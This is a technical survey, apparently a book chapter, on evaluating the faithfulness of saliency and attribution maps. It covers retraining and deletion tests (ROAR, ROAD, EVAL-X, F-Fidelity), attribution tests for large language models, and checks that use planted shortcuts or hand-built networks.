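On three large sets of photographs, gradient maps, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. SmoothGrad did no better. Two of its variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. The first squares the gradients before averaging them, and the second measures how much they vary between noisy copies of the image.

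These results come from retrained networks and so are only indirect evidence about the network that the maps describe, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network. But a new network can learn from pixels that the original could not use, as the 63.53% accuracy on damaged photographs shows. ROAR measures how much information about the label is lost when the pixels chosen by a map are deleted. This measurement is a good guide to the original network only if that network used the information.

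Song, Cha and Seo (2023) give an example of this gap in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Each input has two random binary features, and the label always equals the first. A map that always ranks the first feature highest gets the best possible ROAR score, because deleting that feature leaves nothing to learn from, even though the map does not depend on the model. If a badly trained model relied on the second feature, a correct map would highlight that feature and get a bad score.

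### Redundant words and the recursive version

Retraining can also mislead when features are redundant. Suppose every positive review contains both "good" and "great", but the original classifier uses only "good". A correct map highlights "good". The tester deletes that word from every review and trains a new classifier, which learns to use "great" instead. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the map fails the test even though it was correct.

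*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with Recursive ROAR. The method replaces the highest-ranked 10% of words with mask tokens, retrains the model, computes new maps from the retrained model, and then masks the next 10%. In the example, the second round of maps would highlight "great", and accuracy would fall when that word was deleted. On the artificial data with 16 features, where the four useful ones are redundant, Recursive ROAR matched the ideal order of deletion, unlike ordinary ROAR.

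They tested four importance measures on eight datasets and summarised each curve in one number. A score of 0 means the measure did no better than random masking, and 100 means performance immediately dropped to the level it reaches when every word is masked. No measure was consistently best. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored −13.9 with an LSTM but 56.7 with RoBERTa, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

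Madsen and colleagues state that the method evaluates an architecture, not a single trained model. The recursion also moves the test further from the original map, because every ranking after the first describes a retrained model. The test can show whether a saliency method tends to work for RoBERTa on a given task, but not whether a particular heatmap was right.

Retraining can also let a map reveal the label. If the maps mark "bad" as evidence for a negative review, the tester masks it in negative reviews but may leave it in positive ones. "Bad" then indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues found that performance sometimes rose as they masked more words. They argue that this leakage can make a measure look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

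### Leakage through the shape of the mask

The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, and the tester covers it with grey. A new network can then learn the answer from the position of the grey patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

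To see how much this matters on real photographs, they trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. On CIFAR-10 it reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images. Rong and colleagues express the problem as an identity:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, x′ is the altered image, C is the class and M is the mask. The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class that the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask itself. The third is the information the mask would still add once the altered image is known. If the deleted pixels are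 an obvious grey, the image reveals the mask completely, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), hides the mask by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four that share a side with it each have a weight of 1/6, and the four at the corners each have a weight of 1/12. If the side neighbours all have a value of 0.6 and the corner neighbours 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the averages.

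Filling in the deleted pixels by interpolation made the test more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods twice, once by deleting the most important pixels first and once by deleting the least important first. With a fixed colour and retraining, the rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. With interpolation, it was 0.61.

Interpolation also made retraining almost unnecessary. Rankings of saliency methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 when a fixed colour replaced the deleted pixels. ROAD therefore skips the retraining and uses the original network. Testing one saliency method on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

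Consistency doesn't prove that the rankings are right, because two versions of a test can share a bias. Interpolation may also delete very little. If a map highlights isolated pixels in a smooth area, interpolating from their neighbours restores them almost exactly, so the prediction should barely change. The same number of pixels in one solid block would be much harder to restore. ROAD can therefore penalise a scattered map even when it is correct. It also doesn't work for text, because the average of two neighbouring words is not a word.

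### Why compact maps have an advantage

Song and colleagues found that both ROAR and ROAD favour smooth, compact maps. They first tested two kinds of random deletion, neither of which used any information about a model, on photographs of 200 bird species. One deleted scattered pixels and the other deleted a single rectangle of the same total area. With half of each picture gone, retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy after scattered deletion and 28.2% after rectangular deletion. With 90% gone, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%.

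A map that highlights compact regions can therefore score better than randomly scattered pixels because of its shape alone. This may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects, while the methods that failed removed pixels from all over the image.

Song and colleagues blurred saliency maps before testing them. Gaussian blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Another smoothing filter did almost as well. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, by the data processing inequality theorem. They conclude that a better score is not by itself evidence of a more informative map.

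That conclusion is correct, but the blurring experiment doesn't show that the improved scores were wrong. Averaging neighbouring scores can remove noise and so improve a ranking, even though it adds no information. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of bias, because their positions had nothing to do with the model or the picture. A fair control for a compact map is a random region with a similar shape.

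### Training a model to expect missing words

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability*, which makes the argument about social misalignment, proposes changing how the model is trained before testing it. The procedure, called counterfactual training, adds a copy of every example in a training batch, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. The model therefore learns to handle inputs with missing words.

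The drawbacks are modest. Each batch doubles in size, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. When the researchers removed random words, the new models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than standard ones. Because the deleted words are random, their positions give no information about the label, which avoids the leakage that affects ROAR.

This training also made misleadingly good scores harder to get on SNLI. The researchers searched at random for sets of words that kept BERT confident. For standard models, the best sets had an average sufficiency of −0.015, so the models were slightly more confident on the fragments than on the full text. After counterfactual training, the average was 0.154. Sufficiency changed little on most of the other datasets, however, so training on fragments doesn't always stop a model from making confident predictions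 from them. Comprehensiveness fell on all the other datasets, in one case from 0.558 to 0.316.

The SNLI result seems to conflict with the control experiment of Feng and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on random fragments didn't lengthen the reduced inputs. But Feng and colleagues trained for uncertainty and searched with gradients, while the later study kept the labels and searched at random. Training on random fragments may protect a model against fragments that are easy to find but not against those found by a more directed search.

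With this remedy, the scores describe the deployed model only if the developer trained that model this way before deploying it. A second model trained just for the test yields scores that describe only itself. The paper warns against choosing a standard model because its scores look better, since part of that advantage comes from how it behaves on strange inputs it was not trained on.

### Separate evaluators and fine-tuned copies

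EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues proposed in 2021, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a second model to evaluate saliency maps. This evaluator learns to predict labels from inputs with features missing. The tester then gives it only the features that a map highlights and checks how well it predicts the label. The tester can reuse one evaluator for many maps, so EVAL-X takes much less computation than ROAR.

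The weakness, as *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability* points out, is that the evaluator is not the model that made the prediction. If the original model relies on a hospital's logo in the corner of a scan and the evaluator relies on the lesion, a correct map of the original will highlight the logo and may score badly. A tester could reduce this problem by training the evaluator to copy the original's predictions instead of the correct labels. Even then, the two models could agree on full scans while relying on different features.

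F-Fidelity, which Song and colleagues cite when discussing the out-of-distribution problem, stays closer to the original model. It fine-tunes the model on randomly masked inputs and uses the fine-tuned version to score maps. The test deletes only a random share of the highlighted features at a time, so that no input is missing more than the inputs used in fine-tuning were. The fine-tuning masks don't depend on any map, so one fine-tuned model can be used to test every saliency method. But fine-tuning can change what a model relies on. Before using the scores, a tester should at least compare the two versions' predictions and maps on intact inputs, though matching results would not prove that both versions work the same way.

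### Making a transformer ignore part of its input

Transformers let researchers mask deleted features instead of replacing them, an option most other networks lack. A transformer processes an input as a series of tokens, which may be pieces of text or patches of an image, and each token draws information from the others through attention. Attention masking sets the weights on the deleted tokens to zero, so the other tokens receive no information from them. This needs no extra training and tests the original model.

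Attention masking keeps the remaining tokens in their original positions. If a tester masks the second word of a sentence, the third word stays third, whereas cutting the second word out would move the third into its place. The gap that masking leaves may still be out of distribution for a model trained without such gaps, so attention masking reduces the problem without solving it.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability* compared five ways of removing words from inputs to BERT and RoBERTa:

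- attention masking
- a mask token in place of the word
- cutting the word out
- a zero embedding in place of the word
- averaging the predictions over words that a language model suggests for the gap

The researchers deleted random words in several ways and measured the remaining accuracy, reasoning that a less strange input should reduce accuracy less. Attention masking and mask tokens preserved the most accuracy. With BERT on film-review sentiment, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with a zero embedding than with a mask token, which is also a reason to be cautious about integrated gradients with zero embeddings. After counterfactual training, the differences between the methods they retested almost disappeared.

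Averaging over suggested words was often more than ten points worse than the best method, but this is weak evidence against averaging. For the other four methods, the researchers deleted ten random sets of words from each text and took a majority vote over the ten predictions, which could raise accuracy on its own. Averaging was so slow that they used only one set.

### Choosing a procedure

The choice should depend on the question the tester wants to answer. ROAR and EVAL-X suit a researcher who wants to know which parts of a scan carry information about a disease. A developer who wants to know why a particular model made a prediction needs a test that keeps the original model, such as attention masking for a transformer or ROAD for another image network. If the model hasn't been trained yet, training it on masked inputs from the start is the best option, as long as a small loss of accuracy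 is acceptable.

For text, mask tokens are a reasonable choice when the model was pretrained with them, as BERT was, and the tester can't change the model's attention. They make less sense for models that have no mask token, including many generative language models.

Two quick checks can rule out a bad replacement value before the test begins. The first is to run the model on an input with every feature replaced. A confident prediction means the replacement value itself acts as evidence. The second is to delete features at random and measure how fast confidence falls. If deleting a random 5% of a picture ruins the prediction, as black patches may have done with the breast scans, deleting the features that a correct map ranks highest can't lower confidence much more.

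The tester should then score every map, as well as random rankings and random regions of a similar shape, with at least two replacement values that pass these checks. If one map beats another with zeros but loses to it with the average colour, the test hasn't shown that either is more faithful. Publishing both results is better than choosing one after seeing the scores.

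## Testing attributions for large language models

A deletion test on a classifier tracks the model's confidence in one label. A large language model writes its answer token by token, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written. A tester must choose which output to score, what to delete, and whether to let the model write a new answer after each deletion. These choices can change which saliency map scores best, just as the replacement value can.

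### Scoring a written answer

The simplest option is to score a single token. If the prompt tells a model to answer only "Positive" or "Negative", the tester can track the probability of its answer. Huang and Chan do this for classification tasks. At every fifth token of a longer answer, they compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens with and without the deletion, then average the differences.

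Another option is to keep the original answer fixed and measure how probable it remains. Multiplying the probabilities of its tokens would give long answers tiny scores, so Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, use the length-normalized likelihood,

exp[(1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | altered prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)],

where y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a length-normalized likelihood of 0.71. The averaging can hide the part that matters, however. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, and a deletion cuts one of them to 0.01. The score falls only from 0.90 to 0.86, even if that token was the number the user had asked for.

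The tester can also let the model write a new answer and compare it with the old one. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, had Llama-3.1-8B write biographies from lists of facts. They measured how well an original sentence was preserved when the prompt contained only the facts a method selected, and subtracted how well it was preserved without those facts. The table gives this difference, where higher is better, for three measures: whether a second model judges that the new text implies the old sentence, how close in meaning the most similar new sentence is to the old one, and how probable the old sentence is.

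| How the facts were selected | Implication | Similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the wording of facts and output | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| LIME, using only the model's text | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| The method they propose | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Asking Llama to explain itself | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| At random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Word matching ranks first on probability and second on similarity even though it does not use the model, but it ranks only fourth on implication. Its attributions may often be right, since the task is to restate the listed facts. Rezaee and colleagues prefer the implication measure because methods that compute their scores from probabilities have an advantage on the probability measure. But they removed the option of judging a text neutral, so a new text that neither supports nor contradicts the old sentence can still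 score well.

The random selections were also sparse, which helps explain their negative gaps. Keeping 2 facts out of 15 leaves the model with far fewer facts than removing 2 does. A method that selected most of the facts would tend to get a positive gap even if it chose them at random.

### Tokens, sentences and likely alternatives

A tester can delete tokens, sentences or, in a system that retrieves sources, whole documents. Deleting larger units takes fewer runs of the model and leaves the remaining text more readable, but the map can't show which word in a sentence mattered.

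Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid deletion by averaging over the tokens that could have stood in the same place. Their score for a prompt token is

log [P(r | p) / Σ_w P(r | p with w in that place) · P(w | rest of prompt)],

where p is the prompt, r is the model's response and w runs over the vocabulary. Suppose only two words fit the gap, each with a probability of 0.5, and the response has a probability of 0.08 with the original word and 0.02 with the other. The average is 0.05, so the score is log 1.6, or 0.47.

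If the rest of the prompt makes the original word 99% certain, the average rises to 0.0794 and the score drops below 0.01, even though swapping the word would still cut the probability of the response by three quarters. So a predictable word scores close to zero no matter how much the model relies on it. Similarly, an image generator that restores the snow behind a husky hides the network's reliance on snow.

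### Answers from memory and from earlier output

A model may not need the text that a tester deletes. Given "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. Where was Marie Curie born?", a language model will probably give the same answer without the first sentence, because it learned the fact in training. Rezaee and colleagues use this kind of memory to explain why much of the output remained when they removed the selected facts. As with the model of "good" and "great", the answer has a second source, but here the tester cannot delete it. Using questions about invented people and places reduces the problem.

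A token can also depend on the model's own earlier output. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic problem with "Three boxes of 4 pens make 12 pens. The answer is 12." If the tester keeps this text fixed and deletes the 4 from the prompt, the last "12" remains probable because the model can copy it from the previous sentence. A saliency map for the last "12" would miss most of what that token depends on if it covered only the prompt.

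Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace this dependence back to the prompt. They apply an existing saliency method to each generated token, scoring the prompt and all earlier output, then set negative scores to zero and scale the rest to add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these scores, the total influence of every token on every later one is

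A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …,

which adds up the paths of every length.

For example, a model might write token c, which depends 0.8 on prompt token a and 0.2 on prompt token b, and then token d, which depends 0.9 on c and 0.1 on b. An ordinary saliency map for d over the prompt assigns 0 to a and 0.1 to b. Tracing the dependence back through c assigns 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to a and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 to b. Yuan and colleagues use nearly the same formula for models that read images and text.

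Walker and Ewetz tested the idea on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracked the probability of the original output. Tracing improved the score in all 80 of their main comparisons. This is good evidence that tracing helps with this test, but they compared each traced map only with its untraced version, so the results don't show how far either was above chance. Two of the five underlying methods also compute their scores by replacing sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, a procedure nearly identical to the test.

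They also inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and counted how many of the original sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. Tracing did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. This measure assumes that the model uses every original sentence about equally. If the model ignored one, a faithful map would score lower for giving that sentence no credit.

### Comparing a map with 50 random ones

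Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, test each map against chance and with two ways of removing text.

1. Keep the 20% of tokens that the map ranks highest, remove the rest, and record the model's score s for its original prediction.
2. Convert the result into normalized score retention, (s(kept) − s(empty)) / (s(full) − s(empty)), where "empty" means the instruction with no text to classify.
3. Do the same for 50 random sets containing the same number of tokens.
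4. Compute the win rate, which is the share of random sets that the map beats, and a p-value, (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / 51.
5. Repeat with the other way of removing text.

For example, a model labels the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive with a confidence of 0.78. An attention map highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". The confidence is 0.72 with only those two words and 0.50 with no review, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. If the map beats 46 of the 50 random word sets, its win rate is 92%.

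The second way of removing text fills the gaps with tokens from other examples, excluding any closely tied to a label. The review becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", the confidence is 0.61, and retention falls to 0.39. The win rate is now 68%. Infilling keeps the text at its original length, but the result is hardly natural English, so the input is still strange, though in a different way.

The win rate and the p-value can support different conclusions. Basu and Chakraborty describe 46 wins (92%) as strong evidence, but p = 5/51 = 0.098, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. With 34 wins (68%), p = 17/51 = 0.33. They label that result "weakly faithful", although it counts as faithful under their 60% cutoff. Very short texts also limit the win rate. Five words contain only ten pairs, so about one random pair in ten will be the highlighted pair itself, which produces a tie and doesn't count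 as a win.

DeYoung and colleagues had already averaged ten random rankings for each dataset. The test here adds a comparison for every input, which shows how often a map beats chance as well as by how much. However, retention measures only sufficiency, so a map that misses a redundant word can still beat chance.

### Results on seven language models

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient maps on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used four English tasks: classifying the sentiment of short film reviews, the sentiment of long film reviews, the relation between two sentences (e-SNLI) and the topic of news stories. In the deletion test, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and map had a win rate below 50%, meaning the map did worse than random tokens.

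Gradient maps account for 14 of the 18 win rates. In the review above, Llama 3.1's gradient map ranked "a" first and missed the adjectives, and it beat none of the random sets. But six of the 18 win rates were above 47% and are probably no different from chance, since the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 34.2% extended 5.5 points either way, from 28.7% to 39.7%. Counting ties as losses also lowers the win rate expected by chance to slightly below 50%.

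The table shows how much the removal method could matter for attention maps.

| Model and task | Win rate with deletion (%) | Win rate with infilling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1, long reviews | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek, short reviews | 62.2 | 53.9 |
| Mistral, news topics | 51.7 | 42.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3 | 77.5 |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the attention map looks excellent when tested by deleting text but worse than chance when tested by infilling. This gap between the methods is the largest, nearly twice the size of the next. The gradient map scored about 83% with both methods. On the three tasks with short texts, the median gap was 1.7 percentage points. In 5 of 28 attention comparisons, changing the removal method moved the win rate across 55%, the level Basu and Chakraborty treat as positive evidence. They recommend reporting both results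 and treating any disagreement as uncertainty about the map.

The results also depend on how the prompt is worded. With GPT-2 and short reviews, the win rate of attention ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five phrasings of the same task. On e-SNLI, GPT-2's accuracy was between 31% and 34%, no better than guessing among three labels. Results from a model that is guessing are a poor guide to models that can do the task, although a map may be faithful to either.

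A good average score doesn't show that each heatmap is valid. When Basu and Chakraborty ran the test on BERT, the gradient maps for 57.4% of long film reviews were significantly better than random after correction for multiple tests. On three other datasets, including e-SNLI, no map from any of the four methods met that standard.

Win rates barely correlated with how well the maps matched the words people had marked as evidence (every correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value). A plausible map was therefore no more likely to be faithful, though the samples were too small to rule out a weak relationship.

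All of these token-level results come from classification tasks, and those for the language models cover only two saliency methods. Integrated gradients took too much memory to run on the larger models.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Soft perturbation uses the size of the saliency scores as well as their order, whereas a test that keeps a fixed share of the tokens uses only the order. It keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, which must lie between 0 and 1, and otherwise sets the token's embedding to zero. To test comprehensiveness, it instead removes each token with that probability. The tester measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change, averaged over several random draws.

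Huang and Chan tested Llama-3.1-8B on long film reviews and found that random scores kept an expected 80 words, compared with 20 for DeepLIFT and 18 for integrated gradients. With so much more text left, random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency and beat every established method in the comparison. The best of those methods got 0.089.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. Suppose one map gives two words scores of 0.81 and 0.09 and another gives them 0.9 and 0.3. The first keeps 45% of the text on average and the second 60%. With a target of 60%, α is 1/2 for the first map, which turns its scores into 0.9 and 0.3, the same as the second map's. Any difference in their original results therefore came from how much text they kept. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting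 curve.

After the correction, all eight saliency methods beat random scores on average sufficiency for Llama-3.1-8B. Most did so only when the test kept more than half of the text. The results therefore give little support for relying on only the few brightest words in a heatmap.

The results for average comprehensiveness were less clear. Attention and two other methods scored below random, while Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, came first with 0.919. One question-answering dataset, BoolQ, dominates that average because its scores range from about 1.6 to 2.4, while scores on all the other datasets are below 0.9. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM drops to fourth and attention moves above random.

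Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests on the three classification datasets. Attention was among the best methods in these tests, and Grad-ELLM did worse on insertion. They attribute this to Grad-ELLM spreading credit over many words, which makes the exact ranking of the words sensitive to noise. The correction makes soft perturbation fairer, but it doesn't settle which kind of test to believe. A text with zeroed embeddings is also still unlike anything the model normally receives.

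### Which comparisons include a control

The table compares how these papers tested faithfulness. The model sizes are for those tests only.

| Paper | What replaces removed text | Random control | Second removal method | Largest model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and Chakraborty | Nothing, or tokens from other examples | Yes | Yes | 8 billion |
| Huang and Chan | Zero embeddings | Yes | Ordinary deletion, for classification only | 70 billion |
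| Rezaee and colleagues | Nothing | Yes | No | 9 billion |
| Walker and Ewetz | End-of-sequence tokens | Not in the main results | No | 8 billion |
| Yuan and colleagues | Blur for images, padding for text | Not in the main results | No | 8 billion |

Yuan and colleagues report a large advantage for their method, VTRACE. When they ranked image and text tokens together, its average deletion area was 18.0% lower than that of the best of seven rival methods. They didn't include a random ranking, so readers can't tell whether the rival methods produced good maps or performed close to chance. The order of the methods might also depend on the use of blur and padding, since they didn't test a second replacement value.

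The way they process the curves is another reason to include a random control. After each deletion they record the lowest likelihood so far, so a curve of 1.0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0 becomes 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The score therefore doesn't reflect any recovery in likelihood as more tokens are deleted. This can only lower the area under the deletion curve, and an erratic ranking may benefit most.

### Evidence from larger models

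Huang and Chan repeated the corrected soft test on Llama-3.1-70B, compressed to four bits per weight. All the saliency methods again beat random scores on average sufficiency. On average comprehensiveness, random scores (0.377) beat DeepLIFT (0.370), gradient times input (0.372) and integrated gradients (0.366), but not attention (0.416) or Grad-ELLM (0.420). Using a larger model therefore didn't make the standard gradient methods reliable on this test, though another removal method might have ranked them differently.

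For closed models, outsiders usually can't compute gradients or read attention weights, but they can delete sentences and query the model again. Basu and Chakraborty applied this to the reasoning steps that models write before an answer. They compared ten models across six tasks, using both raw scores and win rates against random steps. They chose cutoffs of 0.5 for raw scores and 55% for win rates, and the two measures gave different results in 53 of 120 cases. In 49 of those, the raw score passed and the win rate did not. On film-review sentiment, for example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama had a comprehensiveness of 0.86 but a win rate of only 20%. Removing almost any steps damaged the output, so the high raw score didn't show that the test had found the important ones.

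Basu and Chakraborty also give preliminary results for three unnamed frontier models, using a score that is high when removing a fifth of the reasoning steps affects the answer and a fifth of the steps alone is not enough to produce it. On school mathematics problems, one model scored 0.86 with an accuracy of 93%, while another scored 0.01 with an accuracy of 95%. They call the second model's reasoning "decorative". The result shows that its answers hardly depended on the deleted steps, but a model that can solve a problem without writing anything down would get the same score even if every step it wrote accurately described its method.

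## Checking the tests themselves

The same saliency map can pass one deletion test and fail another, so researchers also need to check the tests. The most direct way is to run them on a model already known to rely on certain features. Researchers can create such a model by training it on data with a planted shortcut, a feature that gives away the label, or by building it by hand.

### Shortcuts planted in text

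In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted special tokens in short and long film reviews and in Wikipedia comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless.

1. Choose a shortcut, such as a single token that decides the label.
2. Copy some of the texts, insert the shortcut at random positions, and set the labels to match it. Add the copies to the original data, which makes the dataset 20% larger.
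3. Train one model on the mixed data and a second model of the same design on the original data.
4. Check that the model trained on the mixed data uses the shortcut.
5. Compute maps for new texts containing the shortcut. If it has k tokens, record what share of the k highest-ranked tokens belong to it. This share is the precision.

They used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one token decides the label. In the second, a token decides the label only if a "context" token is also present. In the third, two tokens appear together and their order decides the label. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would predict the label poorly.

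Step 4 tests both models on texts that all contain the shortcut. The model trained on the mixed data should be almost always right, and the other should do no better than guessing. Their accuracies were at least 99.7% and 50%, respectively. These checks don't fully test the context shortcut, because a model that ignored the context token would also get all of these texts right. The extra single tokens in training discourage this, but a tester could rule it out by running the model on texts without the context token.

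The table gives the lowest and highest precision over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.37–1.00 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.20–0.60 | 0.38–0.45 |
| Gradient times input | 0.35–1.00 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Integrated gradients, zero embeddings | 0.67–1.00 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word token (LSTM) or mask token (BERT) | 0.71–1.00 | 0.47–0.99 |
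| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.66–1.00 | 0.59–1.00 |

The length of the gradient vector was the best score for BERT but often found only one of the two tokens for the LSTM. The mean of the vector's entries, in which positive and negative values can cancel, was nearly useless for BERT. Gradient times input, which guided the original input reduction experiments on LSTM models, found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM but did badly on BERT. Anyone who runs input reduction on BERT should therefore check that the scores reliably identify the tokens the model uses. These results come from one training run per model, so small differences mean little.

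### Shortcuts planted in images

A planted cue can be used to check a saliency map only if the model can't do the task without the cue. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the label. A network trained on it was also highly accurate when shown only the animal, so a correct map didn't have to highlight the background.

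Zhou and colleagues avoid this by first changing the labels, keeping each with probability r and flipping it otherwise. They then alter every picture whose new label is positive, by adding a watermark, blur or noise or by changing the brightness or hue. A model that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. At r = 0.5, nothing in the original picture predicts the label. A model that scores over 95% must be using the alteration.

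The right answer includes every place where an alteration could appear, even in unaltered pictures. A network can classify a picture as negative because its corner has no watermark, and a map that highlights the empty corner is then correct.

They trained 100 networks to tell apart pairs of similar bird species with r = 0.5, and 70% of them passed the 95% mark. For these, nearly all of the saliency should fall inside the altered region. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of the saliency in regions that covered 40% of the picture. A map with equal scores everywhere would have 40% of its saliency there.

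This measure is stricter than the precision Bastings and colleagues used, because small scores outside the region add up. SHAP's 69% means an average pixel inside the region scored about 3.3 times as much as one outside it, so a reader might still see the region clearly in the heatmap. But the results varied with the type of alteration, and the maps often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence.

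In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to beer reviews and changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. The model exceeded 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. One possible reason is that the model applied attention after an LSTM had mixed information from neighbouring words, so attention to one word's position could draw on evidence from another word.

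### Looking for a cue nobody knows about

A developer who already suspects a cue can test the model with and without it, so maps would be more useful if they revealed cues that nobody suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether maps do this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs.

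To check whether a model used a cue, they added the cue to images the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model spurious if it then assigned more than 85% of the images to the cue's class, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class. They then compared maps using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the randomization tests. The table shows how closely the maps for tagged images resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag.

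| Method | Hand X-rays, spurious model | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, spurious model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The ideal map highlights the tag. Only the spurious model's maps should resemble it, because the normal model hardly reacts to the tag. Yet the normal model's maps also resembled the ideal map, and on the dog photographs its gradient maps did so more closely than the spurious model's. A developer who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not conclude that the model relied on it.

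None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew to look for it. If a developer inspects only images without the tag, even a correct map cannot highlight it. This limit applies to any method that maps individual inputs.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate on a five-point scale whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for the normal model and 3 for the spurious one, whether or not participants had been warned about possible cues. The maps may therefore have helped a little, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so these participants didn't reject the spurious model. Only people who had been warned and saw explanations based on named concepts, such as "stripes", rejected it, with a median of 2.

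*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on this work but argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation.

### Models built by hand

Two equally accurate networks can rely on different features, so training always leaves some doubt about what a model has learned. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) avoid this doubt by setting the weights of small networks by hand. They pair each network with artificial data to test one kind of behaviour, much as programmers test one function at a time.

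One network gives weight to a feature even when its value is zero, as a medical model should when a patient's heart rate is zero. Gradient times input misses such a feature, as it does pixels with the value zero. In another network, one feature cancels the effect of a second. Lee and colleagues give the example of a normal temperature, which is less reassuring if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. Other networks change a feature's weight depending on a second feature, or compute logical formulas.

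Even if we know every weight in a network, we may not know what its map should be. One network has features that add the same amount to the raw score of every class. If the raw scores are 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and they stay the same when both scores rise by 5. The benchmark's target score for these features is zero, which is right for a map of the probabilities, but a map of one class's raw score should give them credit. The benchmark also has target scores for "or", although the example of "good" and "great" shows that no pair of scores can match the effect of every deletion.

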